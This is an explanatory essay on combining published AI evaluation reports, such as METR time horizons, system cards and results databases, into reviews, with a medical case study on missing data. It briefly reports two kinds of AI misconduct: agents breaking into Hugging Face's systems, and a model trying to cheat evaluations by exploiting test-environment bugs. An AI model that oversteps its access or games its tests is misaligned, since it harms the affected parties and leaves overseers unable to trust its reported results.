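# Combining published AI evaluation reports to answer questions they were not written for

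## What it means to answer a question from reports written for another purpose

Evidence synthesis combines results from many reports, by stated rules, to answer one question. Medicine and the social sciences have used it for decades, mostly on studies designed to answer roughly the reviewer's question. In artificial intelligence, developers, testing institutes and academics publish many scores for AI systems, but a person who wants to know whether a system can do a particular job, or whether it will behave safely while doing it, will often find that nobody ran that test and that the only reports available are on related questions.

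One such question is whether an AI agent, as of late 2026, can finish without human help a software project that takes a skilled engineer a 40-hour week. (An agent is a language model inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a working loop.) The best-known relevant measurements come from METR, a non-profit institute that tests AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. But METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, carried a warning from May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks then in use. Estimates below 16 hours were also imprecise. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*,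 pointed out that METR's 12-hour estimate for the model Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, too wide to show whether the model's time horizon reached 40 hours.

In November METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, some of them more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This update is the place to start for a question about a working week, but a time horizon is the task length at which a curve fitted to a suite of test tasks crosses 50% success, and those tasks differ from an employer's actual project. Other reports have different limitations. Rein (2026), in *MirrorCode*, presents evidence that AI can already do some weeks-long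 coding tasks, but success on some doesn't establish that AI can do such tasks in general.

### Three ways to review a body of reports

In a systematic review, reviewers answer a narrow question by writing down where they will search, which studies will qualify and how they will judge them before they see the results, so that nobody can quietly drop an inconvenient study later. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, ran one to find out what information should accompany a published AI evaluation. They recorded their plan before they began, collected 748 candidate papers and kept the 52 that met their criteria. Two reviewers then separately extracted and sorted 730 recommendations. Their agreement on the simpler categories, corrected for chance, was between 0.865 and 0.895, where 1 is perfect. The review produced a structured list of things to report, which shows that a systematic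 review can produce something other than a number.

A scoping review maps who has studied which parts of a broad question, by which methods, and where evidence is missing, usually without estimating an effect. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) did something similar with 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems from 2023 to 2025. They scored each report from 0 to 2 on nine kinds of disclosure. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for the access and resources they had, and 0.15 for the integrity of the process, which includes how evaluators were selected and paid. A later reviewer can use these scores to see where the reports disclose little, but not to determine whether any model is safe.

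Meta-analysis statistically combines numerical results from several studies. The analyst averages the studies' estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones, and computes a confidence interval for the average. Most of the benefit is a narrower interval. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025), a guide to judging medical evidence that does not quite fit the question, gives the example of nortriptyline, an antidepressant that doctors tried as an aid to quitting smoking. In one trial of 901 adults, people on the drug were 1.26 times as likely as those on placebo to have quit after a year, but the interval ran from 0.84 to 1.87, which is compatible with fewer people quitting or with many more. A review that added other trials barely changed the estimate, to 1.29, but narrowed the interval to 0.97–1.72. A meta-analysis is normally part of a systematic review, because an average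 of hand-picked studies is worth little.

The choice of review method depends mainly on how alike the studies are. If many of them measured about the same thing, a systematic review with a meta-analysis is the most informative. If they measured different things, an average has no clear meaning, and it is better to set the results side by side. If nobody knows which studies exist, a scoping review comes first, partly to find out whether the narrow question is worth asking yet. The 40-hour question clearly needs a scoping review before anyone attempts an average.

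It also matters who sets the question. Guyatt and colleagues observe that independent reviewers can write criteria that closely fit their own question and keep only the studies that match, so they seldom worry about a mismatch. People who write treatment guidelines must answer the questions that doctors and patients bring them, some of them urgent, using the best evidence available even when it fits badly. A manager deciding whether to hand a week's work to an agent, or an official deciding whether an agent needs regulating, is in the same position as the guideline writer.

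### What AI evaluation reports are for

Reuel and colleagues describe AI evaluation results as scattered across leaderboards, model cards, benchmark papers and company blogs, in incompatible formats. The bigger difficulty is probably that people write each kind of report for a particular purpose, which determines which systems they test, which tasks they use and which results they publish.

A **system card** is the document in which a developer reports a model's evaluations and safeguards at release. The developer writes it to justify the release, so it tends to cover the risks named in the developer's own policy and answers other questions only by chance. Staufer and colleagues note that developers have a vested interest in favourable results. They also found that thoroughness varies considerably within one company. Four Google DeepMind documents had average scores ranging from 0.56 to 1.44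 on the study's scale of 0 to 2.

**Institute reports** usually test for a particular risk. In September METR (2026) published one on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. METR asked whether the model would now dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the model was in development. It had ten business days of access and used five tasks, including a constrained version of a public contest in training a small language model quickly. METR stated that it did not aim to check compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or try to assess the model's alignment. Anthropic could review and edit the text, which also appears in its system card. The five tasks may well be useful to someone studying week-long projects, but METR chose them to study research acceleration.

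A **benchmark paper** introduces a test. It reports scores largely to show that the test works, and the scores go out of date as new models appear. The test also needs tasks that can be scored cheaply and in the same way for every model, which makes them less like ordinary work. *Against the METR graph*, Witkin's critique of the time horizon, quotes the differences that METR itself listed between its tasks and real ones: a computer can score all of METR's tasks, none involves dealing with other agents, few make the model economise on a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes. In January, after revising its suite, METR (2026) stressed the importance of defining the set of tasks on which one wants to measure performance.

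A leaderboard's ranking helps a buyer choose between two models but gives little evidence of whether either can do the job. The order also depends on which benchmarks are included. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports scores on an index that the research organisation Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164, but trails by 164 to 167 on software engineering alone. These scores don't measure how long a project either model can complete or how often it succeeds.

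An **incident report** reconstructs an event, such as the one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is meant to establish what happened, in what order, and which safeguard failed. It can prove that a behaviour is possible but can't show how often it happens, because nobody reports the occasions when nothing went wrong.

Some useful documents fit none of these descriptions, such as OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a company post that tracks how much AI is speeding up AI development. In passing, it gives success rates for agents on real work inside the company. Readers can seldom check such figures against another source. Reuel and colleagues examined about 102,000 published results and found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs.

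### The question in four parts

A reviewer needs to define the question precisely before judging how well a report fits it. Clinical researchers do this with four elements, abbreviated as PICO: the population (which patients), the intervention (which treatment), the comparison (the alternative the other patients get) and the outcome (what the researchers count as success). Guyatt and colleagues call the result the target PICO. The same elements can define a question about AI if the intervention is the system and its setup, and the population is the tasks and the setting in which the system works on them.

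| Clinical element | Element for an AI question | The 40-hour question |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | System and setup | The strongest publicly available agent in late 2026, with a current coding scaffold, ordinary development tools and a written brief; no human help after the start |
| Population | Task and setting | One coherent software project in an organisation's existing code base |
| Comparison | Comparison | A skilled engineer who knows that code base and needs 40 hours for the project without AI |
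| Outcome | Outcome | Software that the person who commissioned it accepts without repairs, in at least half of attempts |

The target question is whether, as of late 2026, the strongest publicly available agent can complete a software project that takes a skilled engineer who knows the code base 40 hours. The agent must work from a written brief without human help, and the person who commissioned the project must accept the result in at least half of attempts.

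Someone else might reasonably fill in the table differently, for example by reading "coherent" another way, and that could change the answer. METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people or copies of a model could work on them in parallel. By the same reasoning, forty small repairs are not a 40-hour project.

The choice of engineer matters even more. METR mostly times skilled professionals who come to a task with little or no background, and it advises readers to think of its two-hour tasks as taking a new hire or a freelancer two hours. An insider would be faster. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a commentary from November 2026, Naam puts the estimated gap between a generally skilled programmer and an expert in the field at up to ten times, so a task that takes the programmer 40 hours could take the expert four. Guyatt and colleagues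 describe a similar problem in medicine, where makers of newer antipsychotic drugs overstated how mild those drugs were by comparing them with inappropriately large doses of older ones. A slow human comparison likewise makes an agent look better, though METR had no such motive and says openly that its times are probably too long for an expert.

Defining the outcome means deciding who judges the work and how often the agent must succeed. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people assess their work as a whole than when a program runs automatic checks on it, and an employer cares about the work as a whole. The word "can" leaves the required success rate open. Succeeding in half of attempts is a low bar for anyone who has to rely on the result, and it does not mean that the agent has an even chance on each project. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes,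 but on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

For the system and setup, the usual obstacle is that reports describe them vaguely. Guyatt and colleagues give the example of cardiac rehabilitation, which researchers described so poorly that the programmes hospitals ran differed substantially from those that had worked in trials. Staufer and colleagues found that only some AI evaluation reports gave detailed information on the scaffold.

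### Direct and indirect evidence

Evidence is direct when its system, task, comparison and outcome all match the target question, and indirect when at least one of them differs. This mismatch, called indirectness, matters only to the extent that it would change the answer. In medicine it often would not. Guyatt and colleagues see little reason to lose confidence in a trial's results because its patients were somewhat older or younger than the target population, since relative effects rarely depend on such differences. AI results seem to transfer less well. Within OpenAI, the company's agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models.

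The same result can be direct evidence for one question and indirect evidence for another. Guyatt and colleagues discuss a trial in Norway, Poland and Sweden that assigned more than 84,000 people either to be invited to bowel cancer screening or not. The invitation cut the risk of bowel cancer by 18%. That figure is direct evidence for a health ministry considering a screening programme, but indirect evidence for a patient deciding whether to attend, because many of those invited never went. An analysis of the Norwegians who did go suggests a reduction of 45%, but with a greater risk of bias. Similarly, a time horizon is direct evidence about METR's tasks but indirect evidence about an employer's tasks.

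The study that the investigators ended up running also matters, and it may differ from the one they planned. In June METR (2026) set out to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the figure depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat, for instance by exploiting bugs in the test environment. A study of how long a task the model could do had partly become a study of which successes to allow.

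Reviewers can make two opposite mistakes with indirect evidence. One is to claim that there is no evidence. Guyatt and colleagues find guideline panels doing this for treatments in children when good trials in adults are available. This can exclude a lot of useful evidence. For example, one review team wanted to know how much bleeding dialysis patients have because of mechanical heart valves, which require long-term anticoagulant drugs. The direct studies gave only very low certainty, so the team pooled five trials of the anticoagulant warfarin in other kinds of patient. They found about three times the rate of bleeding, and rated the conclusion as moderately certain even after lowering the rating because the patients were different. Witkin comes close to the same mistake when he writes that we can learn "almost nothing" from METR's benchmark about whether AI will replace large numbers of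 workers. His complaints about unrealistic tasks are fair, and METR shares several of them. They are reasons to trust the figures less as a guide to real work, but not to discard them.

The other error is to treat a related result as the answer. Guyatt and colleagues give the example of misguided enthusiasm for hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin early in the covid-19 pandemic, which was based on evidence from related conditions. With AI, it is easy to make this error in either direction. Naam reproduces an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours on their own, which would make the answer to the target question very nearly yes. He contrasts this with figures from real work inside two companies, which seem to suggest a clear no. Agents there reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google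 and, after Naam's own adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI.

Neither source answers the question. Todd's figure converts Anthropic's internal index of capability into task lengths, and such conversions need care. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that the step from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Naam's figures come from real work, but only at AI companies, and he requires agents to succeed 80% of the time. That threshold greatly affects the result. By OpenAI's own estimate, agents whose success rate falls below 80% on tasks much longer than 15 minutes still finish 35% of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

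## Finding reports and turning them into comparable records

Answering the 40-hour question starts with a scoping review, for which medicine and social science have a standard procedure. Most of that procedure works for AI evaluations, but the search and the counting need changing. Reviewers have to search beyond the title and abstract of an AI report, which often don't mention the result they want. They also have to count results more carefully, because the same result tends to appear in several places.

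### The stages of a scoping review

Most scoping reviews follow a framework that Hilary Arksey and Lisa O'Malley published in 2005. The reviewer states a question, searches for relevant studies, selects the ones that qualify, charts the data (copies the same pieces of information from every study into a form), and then summarises and reports the results. In an optional sixth stage, the reviewer consults people who work in the field, who may know of studies the search missed. Reviewers usually go back and forth between stages, because the first studies they read show them what else to search for.

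JBI, an Australian organisation that publishes methods for reviewing health evidence, produced its own guidance on scoping reviews in 2014 and later revised it. *Updated methodological guidance for the conduct of scoping reviews* allows a review to include research of any design and sources that are not research, such as policy documents. This is useful for AI, where much of the evidence is in system cards, company posts and incident reports that a stricter review might exclude.

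PRISMA-ScR, a 2018 checklist for writing up the review, has 20 essential items and 2 optional ones. One item asks for the full search used in at least one database, so that someone else can repeat it. The checklist covers reporting, so a reviewer could meet every item after a poor search. *Update to the PRISMA guidelines for network meta-analyses and scoping reviews* (2025), the plan for a revision, mentions automation among the changes since 2018. Researchers working on that revision have found 47 papers that suggest 37 further items. In the meantime, JBI's *Appendix 10.2 PRISMA ScR Extension Fillable Checklist* lists changes that scoping reviewers can adopt from the newer PRISMA statement for systematic reviews.

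The 40-hour question already specifies the system, task, comparison and outcome, so the first stage is done. The search would cover METR's publications, recent system cards, institute reports, papers that introduce benchmarks with long tasks, and company posts about agents at work. A reasonable selection rule would keep any result for an agent whose model came out in the past year, on software tasks that take a skilled person at least four hours. The four-hour limit is arbitrary, so the reviewer should set it before seeing any scores.

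### Searching inside reports

Medical reviewers usually read titles and abstracts first and open only the papers that look relevant. This works when the treatment and outcome are in the abstract. A system card covers dozens of evaluations and has no abstract that lists them all, so a test of week-long coding tasks could easily appear only in an appendix.

When Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, tried to summarise the published evaluations of three models on one page each, the details they needed were scattered or missing. The results for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, were in several tables across the main paper and appendix, and the team often had to consult other papers and benchmark websites to find which metric a score used. For Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, they had to combine the developer documentation with a blog post. The release blog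 for Qwen3-4B-Base gave the number of training languages, 119, but not which ones had been tested, so they worked out the tested languages from the benchmarks.

The reviewer can instead select by content, collecting every document of the right kind from the chosen period, whatever its title, and searching the full text, including tables, footnotes and appendices. Model and benchmark names are the obvious search terms. For the 40-hour question, it would also help to search for units and phrases such as "hours", "human baseline" and "without intervention", because a report may describe a long project without naming a benchmark.

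This approach takes a lot of reading, and much of it yields nothing. *Modelpedia* (2026), for example, catalogues findings about existing AI models from papers accepted at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in 2024 and 2025. Its team scored each paper by keywords in its abstract and peer reviews, adding points for phrases like "we find" and subtracting them for phrases like "we propose". They then had a language model read roughly the top 15% (972 papers), which produced 1,026 findings. About 45% of the selected papers from 2025 yielded no clear finding, and no paper yielded more than five.

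That 45% depends on what the team counted and which papers they checked. They counted only claims about models that already existed, so a paper about a model its authors had trained themselves could be full of results and still yield nothing. The papers had also passed a filter meant to favour those with findings, and the share without any is presumably higher among the other 85%. A reviewer with a narrow question should expect an even lower yield. The *Modelpedia* team write that an observation in an appendix is effectively lost, but their filter uses only abstracts and reviews, so it would tend to miss such papers too. They plan to go through all the papers eventually.

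Many AI results are on web pages that change after publication, so the search also has to follow changelogs. For example, METR added a warning about measurements above 16 hours to its results page in May 2026, and anyone who copied the figures in April and didn't check the page again would have missed it. It helps to save a dated copy of each page and reread the changelog just before finishing the review, although this won't find results that were never published.

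### Reports, evaluations and result records

A report is a document, and an evaluation is a test in which someone runs a system on a set of tasks. A result record contains one score for one system version on one task set under one setup, along with the score's source. One report can contain fifty evaluations, one evaluation can produce several scores, and several reports can repeat the same score. Reviewers who count reports instead of evaluations will therefore misjudge how much evidence they have.

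A benchmark's name is often too vague to identify a record. Reuel and colleagues therefore trace each score through five levels: the family of related benchmarks, the composite index that includes it (if any), the benchmark, the part of the benchmark, and the metric. Their example is the claim that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH. The score is for accuracy on MATH-500, one benchmark in the MATH family, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis. Another leaderboard uses only the hardest MATH problems, known as Level 5, and a score on those would be a different record.

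Recording every published score as a separate result can lead to double counting. Suppose a developer runs its new model once on a coding benchmark, gets 70%, and reports the figure in both the system card and the launch post. A leaderboard that accepts developers' own figures then copies it. An independent institute runs the same test and gets 60%. The reviewer's spreadsheet now has four rows, three of them showing 70%, with an average of 67.5%. But there were only two evaluations, and their results average 65% and differ by ten points.

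Repeated reports of one evaluation can be counted once if each evaluation has its own number, entered on every row that reports it. Copies are usually recognisable because the scores match to the last decimal place and the setup is the same, or because one page credits another. If it isn't clear whether a second score is a copy or a rerun, I would treat it as a copy, because a mistake would then understate the evidence a little rather than inflate it. Even separate evaluations may not be fully independent, for instance when they use the same tasks.

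Inconsistent names cause a related problem. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public repository of evaluation results in which "Claude-3.5-Sonnet", with 610 runs, and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with 604, appear as two models. Together they would be the second most tested model in the repository, just ahead of GPT-4 with 1,211. The repository's software warns contributors about likely duplicates but keeps them, so whoever analyses the data has to remove them. There are probably many, because over 70% of the runs come from alphaXiv, a site built around research papers, and papers often copy baseline scores from earlier papers.

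Reviewers can also merge records that should stay separate. The repository holds two scores, 63.7 and 48.8, for the model LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The scores come from different evaluation software, and both are valid. A reviewer might take one for a correction of the other, but deleting either would lose the evidence that the software can shift the score by 15 points.

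### An extraction form

The extraction form lists the fields that the reviewer fills in for every record. It should follow the four parts of the target question, so that any mismatch is easy to see later. It should also include enough detail about the source for someone else to check the entry. The example below uses the safety score on the card that Dhar and colleagues compiled for OLMo 2. Their card has no place for some of these fields, so a reviewer would have to look them up in the original documents.

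| Field | What the reviewer enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation number | The same number for every copy of an evaluation | 1 |
| System | Developer and exact version | Allen Institute for AI, OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct |
| Setup | Scaffold, tools, prompt, sampling settings, limits on time or tokens | Text only, no worked examples in the prompt; the rest to look up |
| Task set | Name, version, subset, language | Tülu 3 Safety, six datasets, English |
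| Comparison | Human or other baseline, and how the evaluator obtained it | To look up |
| Metric | What counts as success, and who or what judges it | Not publicly available |
| Score | Value, uncertainty, number of tasks and attempts | 80.6, an average over six datasets with no separate scores |
| Evaluator | Developer or independent party | Developer |
| Source | Document and exact place | Technical report, model card and evaluation repository; page to look up |
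| Dates | Test, publication and reading | Report dated 2025; the rest to look up |

The completed record shows that the 80.6 supports few conclusions. Dhar and colleagues could not tell from this average how the model did on toxicity, bias or any other particular risk. The form also needs separate entries for "not reported", "does not apply" and "not yet checked", because an empty cell could mean any of them.

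The metric field matters because programs can calculate the same metric differently. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Batzner and colleagues give two values for Llama-2-7B on the same text, 5.47 and 8.79. The model's total error is the same, but one program divides it by the number of tokens (the word fragments a model processes) and the other by the number of words.

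The setup field needs much more detail for agents. A record for the 40-hour question should give the scaffold, the budget, any human help, the background of the people who set the comparison time, and how attempts to cheat were treated. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol would produce several records under one evaluation number, because the time horizon depended on how those attempts were treated. Cost and running time are also worth recording. On the CocoaBench benchmark, the scaffolds Codex and OpenClaw reached the same accuracy with GPT-5.4, but Codex was cheaper and faster.

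### LLMEvalDB

Filling in such a form by hand is slow, and Park, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Help Uncover Insights about LLMs?*, tried to automate most of it. Their database, LLMEvalDB, covers four older models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro). They started with more than 300,000 papers posted to the preprint server arXiv in 2023 and 2024, and used the source files because programs can read tables more easily in those than in PDFs. They used simple text matching to find tables that mentioned one of the four models, then used a language model to select those that reported benchmark results.

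GPT-4o then copied each relevant score into a fixed set of fields: dataset, subset, model, prompting method, number of worked examples in the prompt, metric and value. Next, it searched the rest of the paper for details missing from the table. In one record, GPT-4 scored 95.0% on SVAMP, a set of primary-school arithmetic problems, when given 12 worked examples and prompted to reason step by step about several problems at once.

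The run took a day, cost less than $500, and produced 18,127 records from 1,737 papers, about one in every 170 papers scanned. The experts whom the team timed took nearly eight minutes a table. At that speed, copying the same data by hand would have taken about 350 hours, not counting the time to find the papers. Half of the records lack the number of worked examples, and 30% lack the prompting method. The team's checks suggest that in most of these cases the paper never gave the information.

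Two doctoral students checked 40 records against the papers. They found the model name and metric correct every time, the value in 98.8% of cases, the dataset name in 95%, and the prompting method in 86.3%. These figures are good, but the sample is small. Even if all 40 entries for a field were correct, the true error rate could still be about 7%, or some 1,300 records in the whole database. The students also checked only records that the system had extracted, so the figures don't measure how many results it missed.

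To test the database, the team asked which tasks benefit when a model reasons step by step, a question other researchers had already answered by hand. They compared scores only if they came from the same table and had the same model, dataset, metric and number of examples. Step-by-step reasoning added 14.6 percentage points on average in mathematics and 8.9 in symbolic reasoning, and much less elsewhere, which agrees with the manual review. When they kept only peer-reviewed papers, the gains were 13.5 and 9.1 points.

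They also found that worked examples help more with coding and with images or sound than with mathematics. Adding examples to step-by-step prompts raised scores by a median of 3 points but didn't increase the advantage of step-by-step prompts over ordinary ones.

These findings may not hold for current models. The method is more useful to a reviewer than the findings, particularly its comparisons within a table, which remove many unrecorded differences in setup. But the method can't be used in the same way to measure a system's absolute performance, which is needed to answer the 40-hour question. System cards also usually come as PDFs or web pages, so a reviewer would have to rebuild the first steps.

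### Every Eval Ever

LLMEvalDB extracts results after publication. Every Eval Ever is an attempt to get evaluators to store results in a common format, and it provides programs that convert existing files and leaderboards to that format. By May 2026 it held more than 200,000 results, originally in 31 formats, for 22,235 model names and 2,273 benchmarks.

Each record describes one run and has four main blocks. The first gives the source, including whether the developer or an independent party did the testing and whether the contributor ran the test or copied the result from a document. The second identifies the model and how the evaluator accessed it. The third holds settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. The fourth contains the scores, the definition of each metric, and whether a high score is good or bad. Batzner and colleagues made only a few fields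 compulsory, because a strict standard would have excluded most existing results.

An optional companion file holds the result for each task, with the prompt and the model's output. This could be the most valuable part for a reviewer with an unusual question. For example, a reviewer interested in 40-hour projects could look only at a benchmark's longest tasks instead of its average.

Individual outputs can also be used to find failures that aren't visible in an average score. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen benchmarks and compared the answers with the official records. On one reasoning test, the model Pythia's official outputs were empty and scored zero, while the rerun produced text and low but non-zero scores. On another test, the two runs used different examples despite following the same recipe.

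Nobody edits a record after the repository accepts it. A correction goes in as a new record that points to the old one, and a retracted record stays in place with a note explaining why it was retracted. A reviewer's own spreadsheet should work the same way, so that readers can see which figures changed and when.

A common format can't supply information that nobody reported. Every record has a model name, but averaged over the 31 formats, 77% of records identify the metric, 30% give the number of samples behind the stated uncertainty, and 23% give the temperature. The automatic checks confirm that a score is in the proper field, but they don't check whether it is correct.

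### What the Evaluation Cards audit means for a reviewer

Reuel and colleagues used this repository to audit how people report AI evaluations, so their figures and those of Batzner and colleagues come from overlapping data. The two sets of figures don't count as independent evidence that settings are missing.

In one analysis of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. For ordinary benchmarks, these settings are the temperature and the maximum output length. For agents, they also include the evaluation software, the evaluation plan and the evaluation limits, and the plan and limits were missing in every case. Without all these settings, a reviewer usually can't repeat a test or work out whether a different setup explains a different score, although the scores may still be correct.

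The missing limits are a particular problem for the 40-hour question, since an agent that ran out of budget after two hours may have failed for that reason alone. Where both a developer and an independent party had reported a result, the independent reports included an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' reports included none. Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps to public reporting. But they measured what had reached the database, so a setting in an appendix that no conversion program reads would also count as missing. It therefore makes sense to check the original report before entering "not reported".

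Because 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs have a single reporter, a reviewer can almost never check a score against a second source. At least in this collection, that reporter is often not the developer. The developer is the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The evaluator field deserves particular attention for agent benchmarks because they are the ones that matter for the 40-hour question.

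The third figure is the easiest to misuse. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases, or 94 of only 181. Among all model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporter, the share was 7.2%, so it depends heavily on how one groups the results.

The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, its scores on two runs under identical conditions would differ by more than 5 percentage points nearly half the time. A reviewer who finds two scores should expect a gap that needs explaining, but can't conclude that half of all published scores are unreliable.

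### Language models as extractors

Reviewers increasingly use language models to fill in their forms. In *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, Tan and D'Souza got much worse results than Park and colleagues, whose reported accuracy makes the practice look safe. They asked GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL to extract increasingly complicated records from 52 papers in five fields, including medicine and civil engineering. They scored the answers from 0 to 1, deducting for both wrong and missed entries.

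The models scored 0.72 for the country of a study and 0.70 for its sample size. They averaged 0.26 for pairs of variables, which required identifying the supposed cause and the outcome. For complete records, which included both variables, the statistical method, the conditions and the effect size, they averaged 0.00.

The difference from LLMEvalDB probably has several causes. Park and colleagues took short records from tables that listed models and scores, and didn't count what they had missed. Tan and D'Souza tried to extract every association from papers that might report dozens. They also relied on one person's annotations as the correct answers and used a language model to judge the close matches, so some of the errors they counted may be mistakes in the annotations or the judging. None of the papers they used were AI evaluations, and newer models may do better. Still, a system card with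 fifty tables looks more like those papers than like a single leaderboard.

The kinds of error are more informative than the scores. In 15.5% of the wrong variable pairs, the models swapped cause and outcome. The equivalent in an AI report would be crediting the tested model with the baseline's score. In 21.6% of the wrong entries in the more complicated tasks, the models found the right variables but attached them to another analysis in the same paper. With an AI report, they might list a score obtained with tools as one obtained without them. The models also left out more results when a paper contained many.

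The models extracted sample sizes fairly well, but small omissions often made their totals wrong. When asked how many papers had a sample of more than 100, they were right only 20% of the time.

The extractor should read one paper at a time, because accuracy can drop when it reads many at once. Qwen3-VL's overall score fell from 0.35 to 0.18 when it received all the papers in a field together, and GPT-5.2's fell from 0.28 to 0.24. An ordinary program should do the counting and averaging. Each record should include the table's title and its row and column headings, so that a person can quickly check whether the score belongs to the right system and setup.

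*Modelpedia* also required its extractor to support the models, datasets and methods it named with quotations from each paper, and a simple program compared the quotations with the text. This catches fabrications, but a genuine quotation can still accompany the wrong number. The extractor also had to list the results it excluded, with a reason for each, which makes omissions much easier to spot.

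Finally, the team had a second model, Claude Opus 5, review all 1,026 findings. It confirmed every one, but disagreed about the main measurement in about 20% of them. A reviewer who intends to combine the numbers would therefore have to look up around 200 measurements. The team call this a small discrepancy, which it may be for a catalogue of findings.

A person still has to check a sample of the records against their sources. To be reasonably sure that fewer than 1% are wrong, a reviewer would need to check about 300 at random and find no mistakes. A review of the 40-hour question would probably produce fewer than 300 records, so it makes sense to check them all.

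## What can be concluded when a report does not mention something

In a review of the 40-hour question, many cells of the extraction form will contain "not reported". For example, the target question requires the agent to work without human help, but a report may give a success rate and leave out whether anyone stepped in. The reviewer then has to decide how strongly the omission suggests that nobody did. Medicine has long faced this problem, because doctors learn about many of a drug's harms from trials designed to show its benefits.

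### Rosiglitazone

Rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia, lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1999 for that reason. Blood sugar was a surrogate outcome, something measured in place of the outcome that matters. Cardiovascular disease causes more than 65% of deaths among people with diabetes, but the early trials were too small to show how the drug affected the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

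Nissen and Wolski (2007), in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death*, used completed trials to study whether the drug affected the risk of heart attack and cardiovascular death. They screened 116 trials, found 48 that met their criteria, and dropped six in which nobody had a heart attack or died of cardiovascular causes. Of the remaining 42 trials, 26 had never appeared in a journal, but the drug's manufacturer had posted summaries of them in an online registry. The trials were not designed to study the heart, so Nissen and Wolski took the heart attacks and deaths from tables of adverse events. Only one trial came with a description of an independent check on whether those events were classified correctly.

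Nissen and Wolski compared patients only within each trial and then combined the comparisons. Adding up the raw totals makes rosiglitazone look slightly safer, with 86 heart attacks among 15,560 people on the drug (0.55%) and 72 among 12,283 in the comparison groups (0.59%). Those totals are misleading because the trials differed in how risky they were and in how they divided their patients. One of the largest had twice as many people in the comparison groups as on rosiglitazone. Nissen and Wolski reported an odds ratio, the odds of an event in one group divided by the odds in the other, which for rare events is close to the ratio of the risks. It was 1.43 for heart attacks (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98) and 1.64 for cardiovascular deaths (0.98 to 2.74). They warned that with so few events, small changes in classification could shift the results.

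Dropping the six trials started a dispute. When neither group has any events, the odds ratio is zero divided by zero, and researchers usually leave the trial out because it can't show which group was at greater risk. Critics objected that this discards many patients who took the drug and came to no harm. Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009), in *Rosiglitazone*, added 12 eligible trials without events to the original 42. They reanalysed all 54 using the risk difference, one group's percentage minus the other's, which still works when both are zero. The increase in heart attacks was no longer statistically significant, though only just (p = 0.06, against the usual cut-off of 0.05). When they kept only trials in which rosiglitazone was the sole difference between the groups, the increase was significant again, at about one extra heart attack for every 476 patients.

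*Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events*, a recent methods paper, describes a related problem in trial data that the FDA received in 2010. Almost all the estimates pointed towards harm, so the dispute was mostly about how sure to be. Trials that recorded no events clearly belong in an estimate of how many patients a drug will injure, but they matter much less for the ratio between the groups. Whether or not an analysis includes these trials, it cannot recover a heart attack that nobody recorded.

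In 66% of those trials, the dropout rate was higher in the comparison group than in the rosiglitazone group. If investigators stopped recording events when patients left, they would have missed more heart attacks in the comparison groups, making rosiglitazone look worse than it was.

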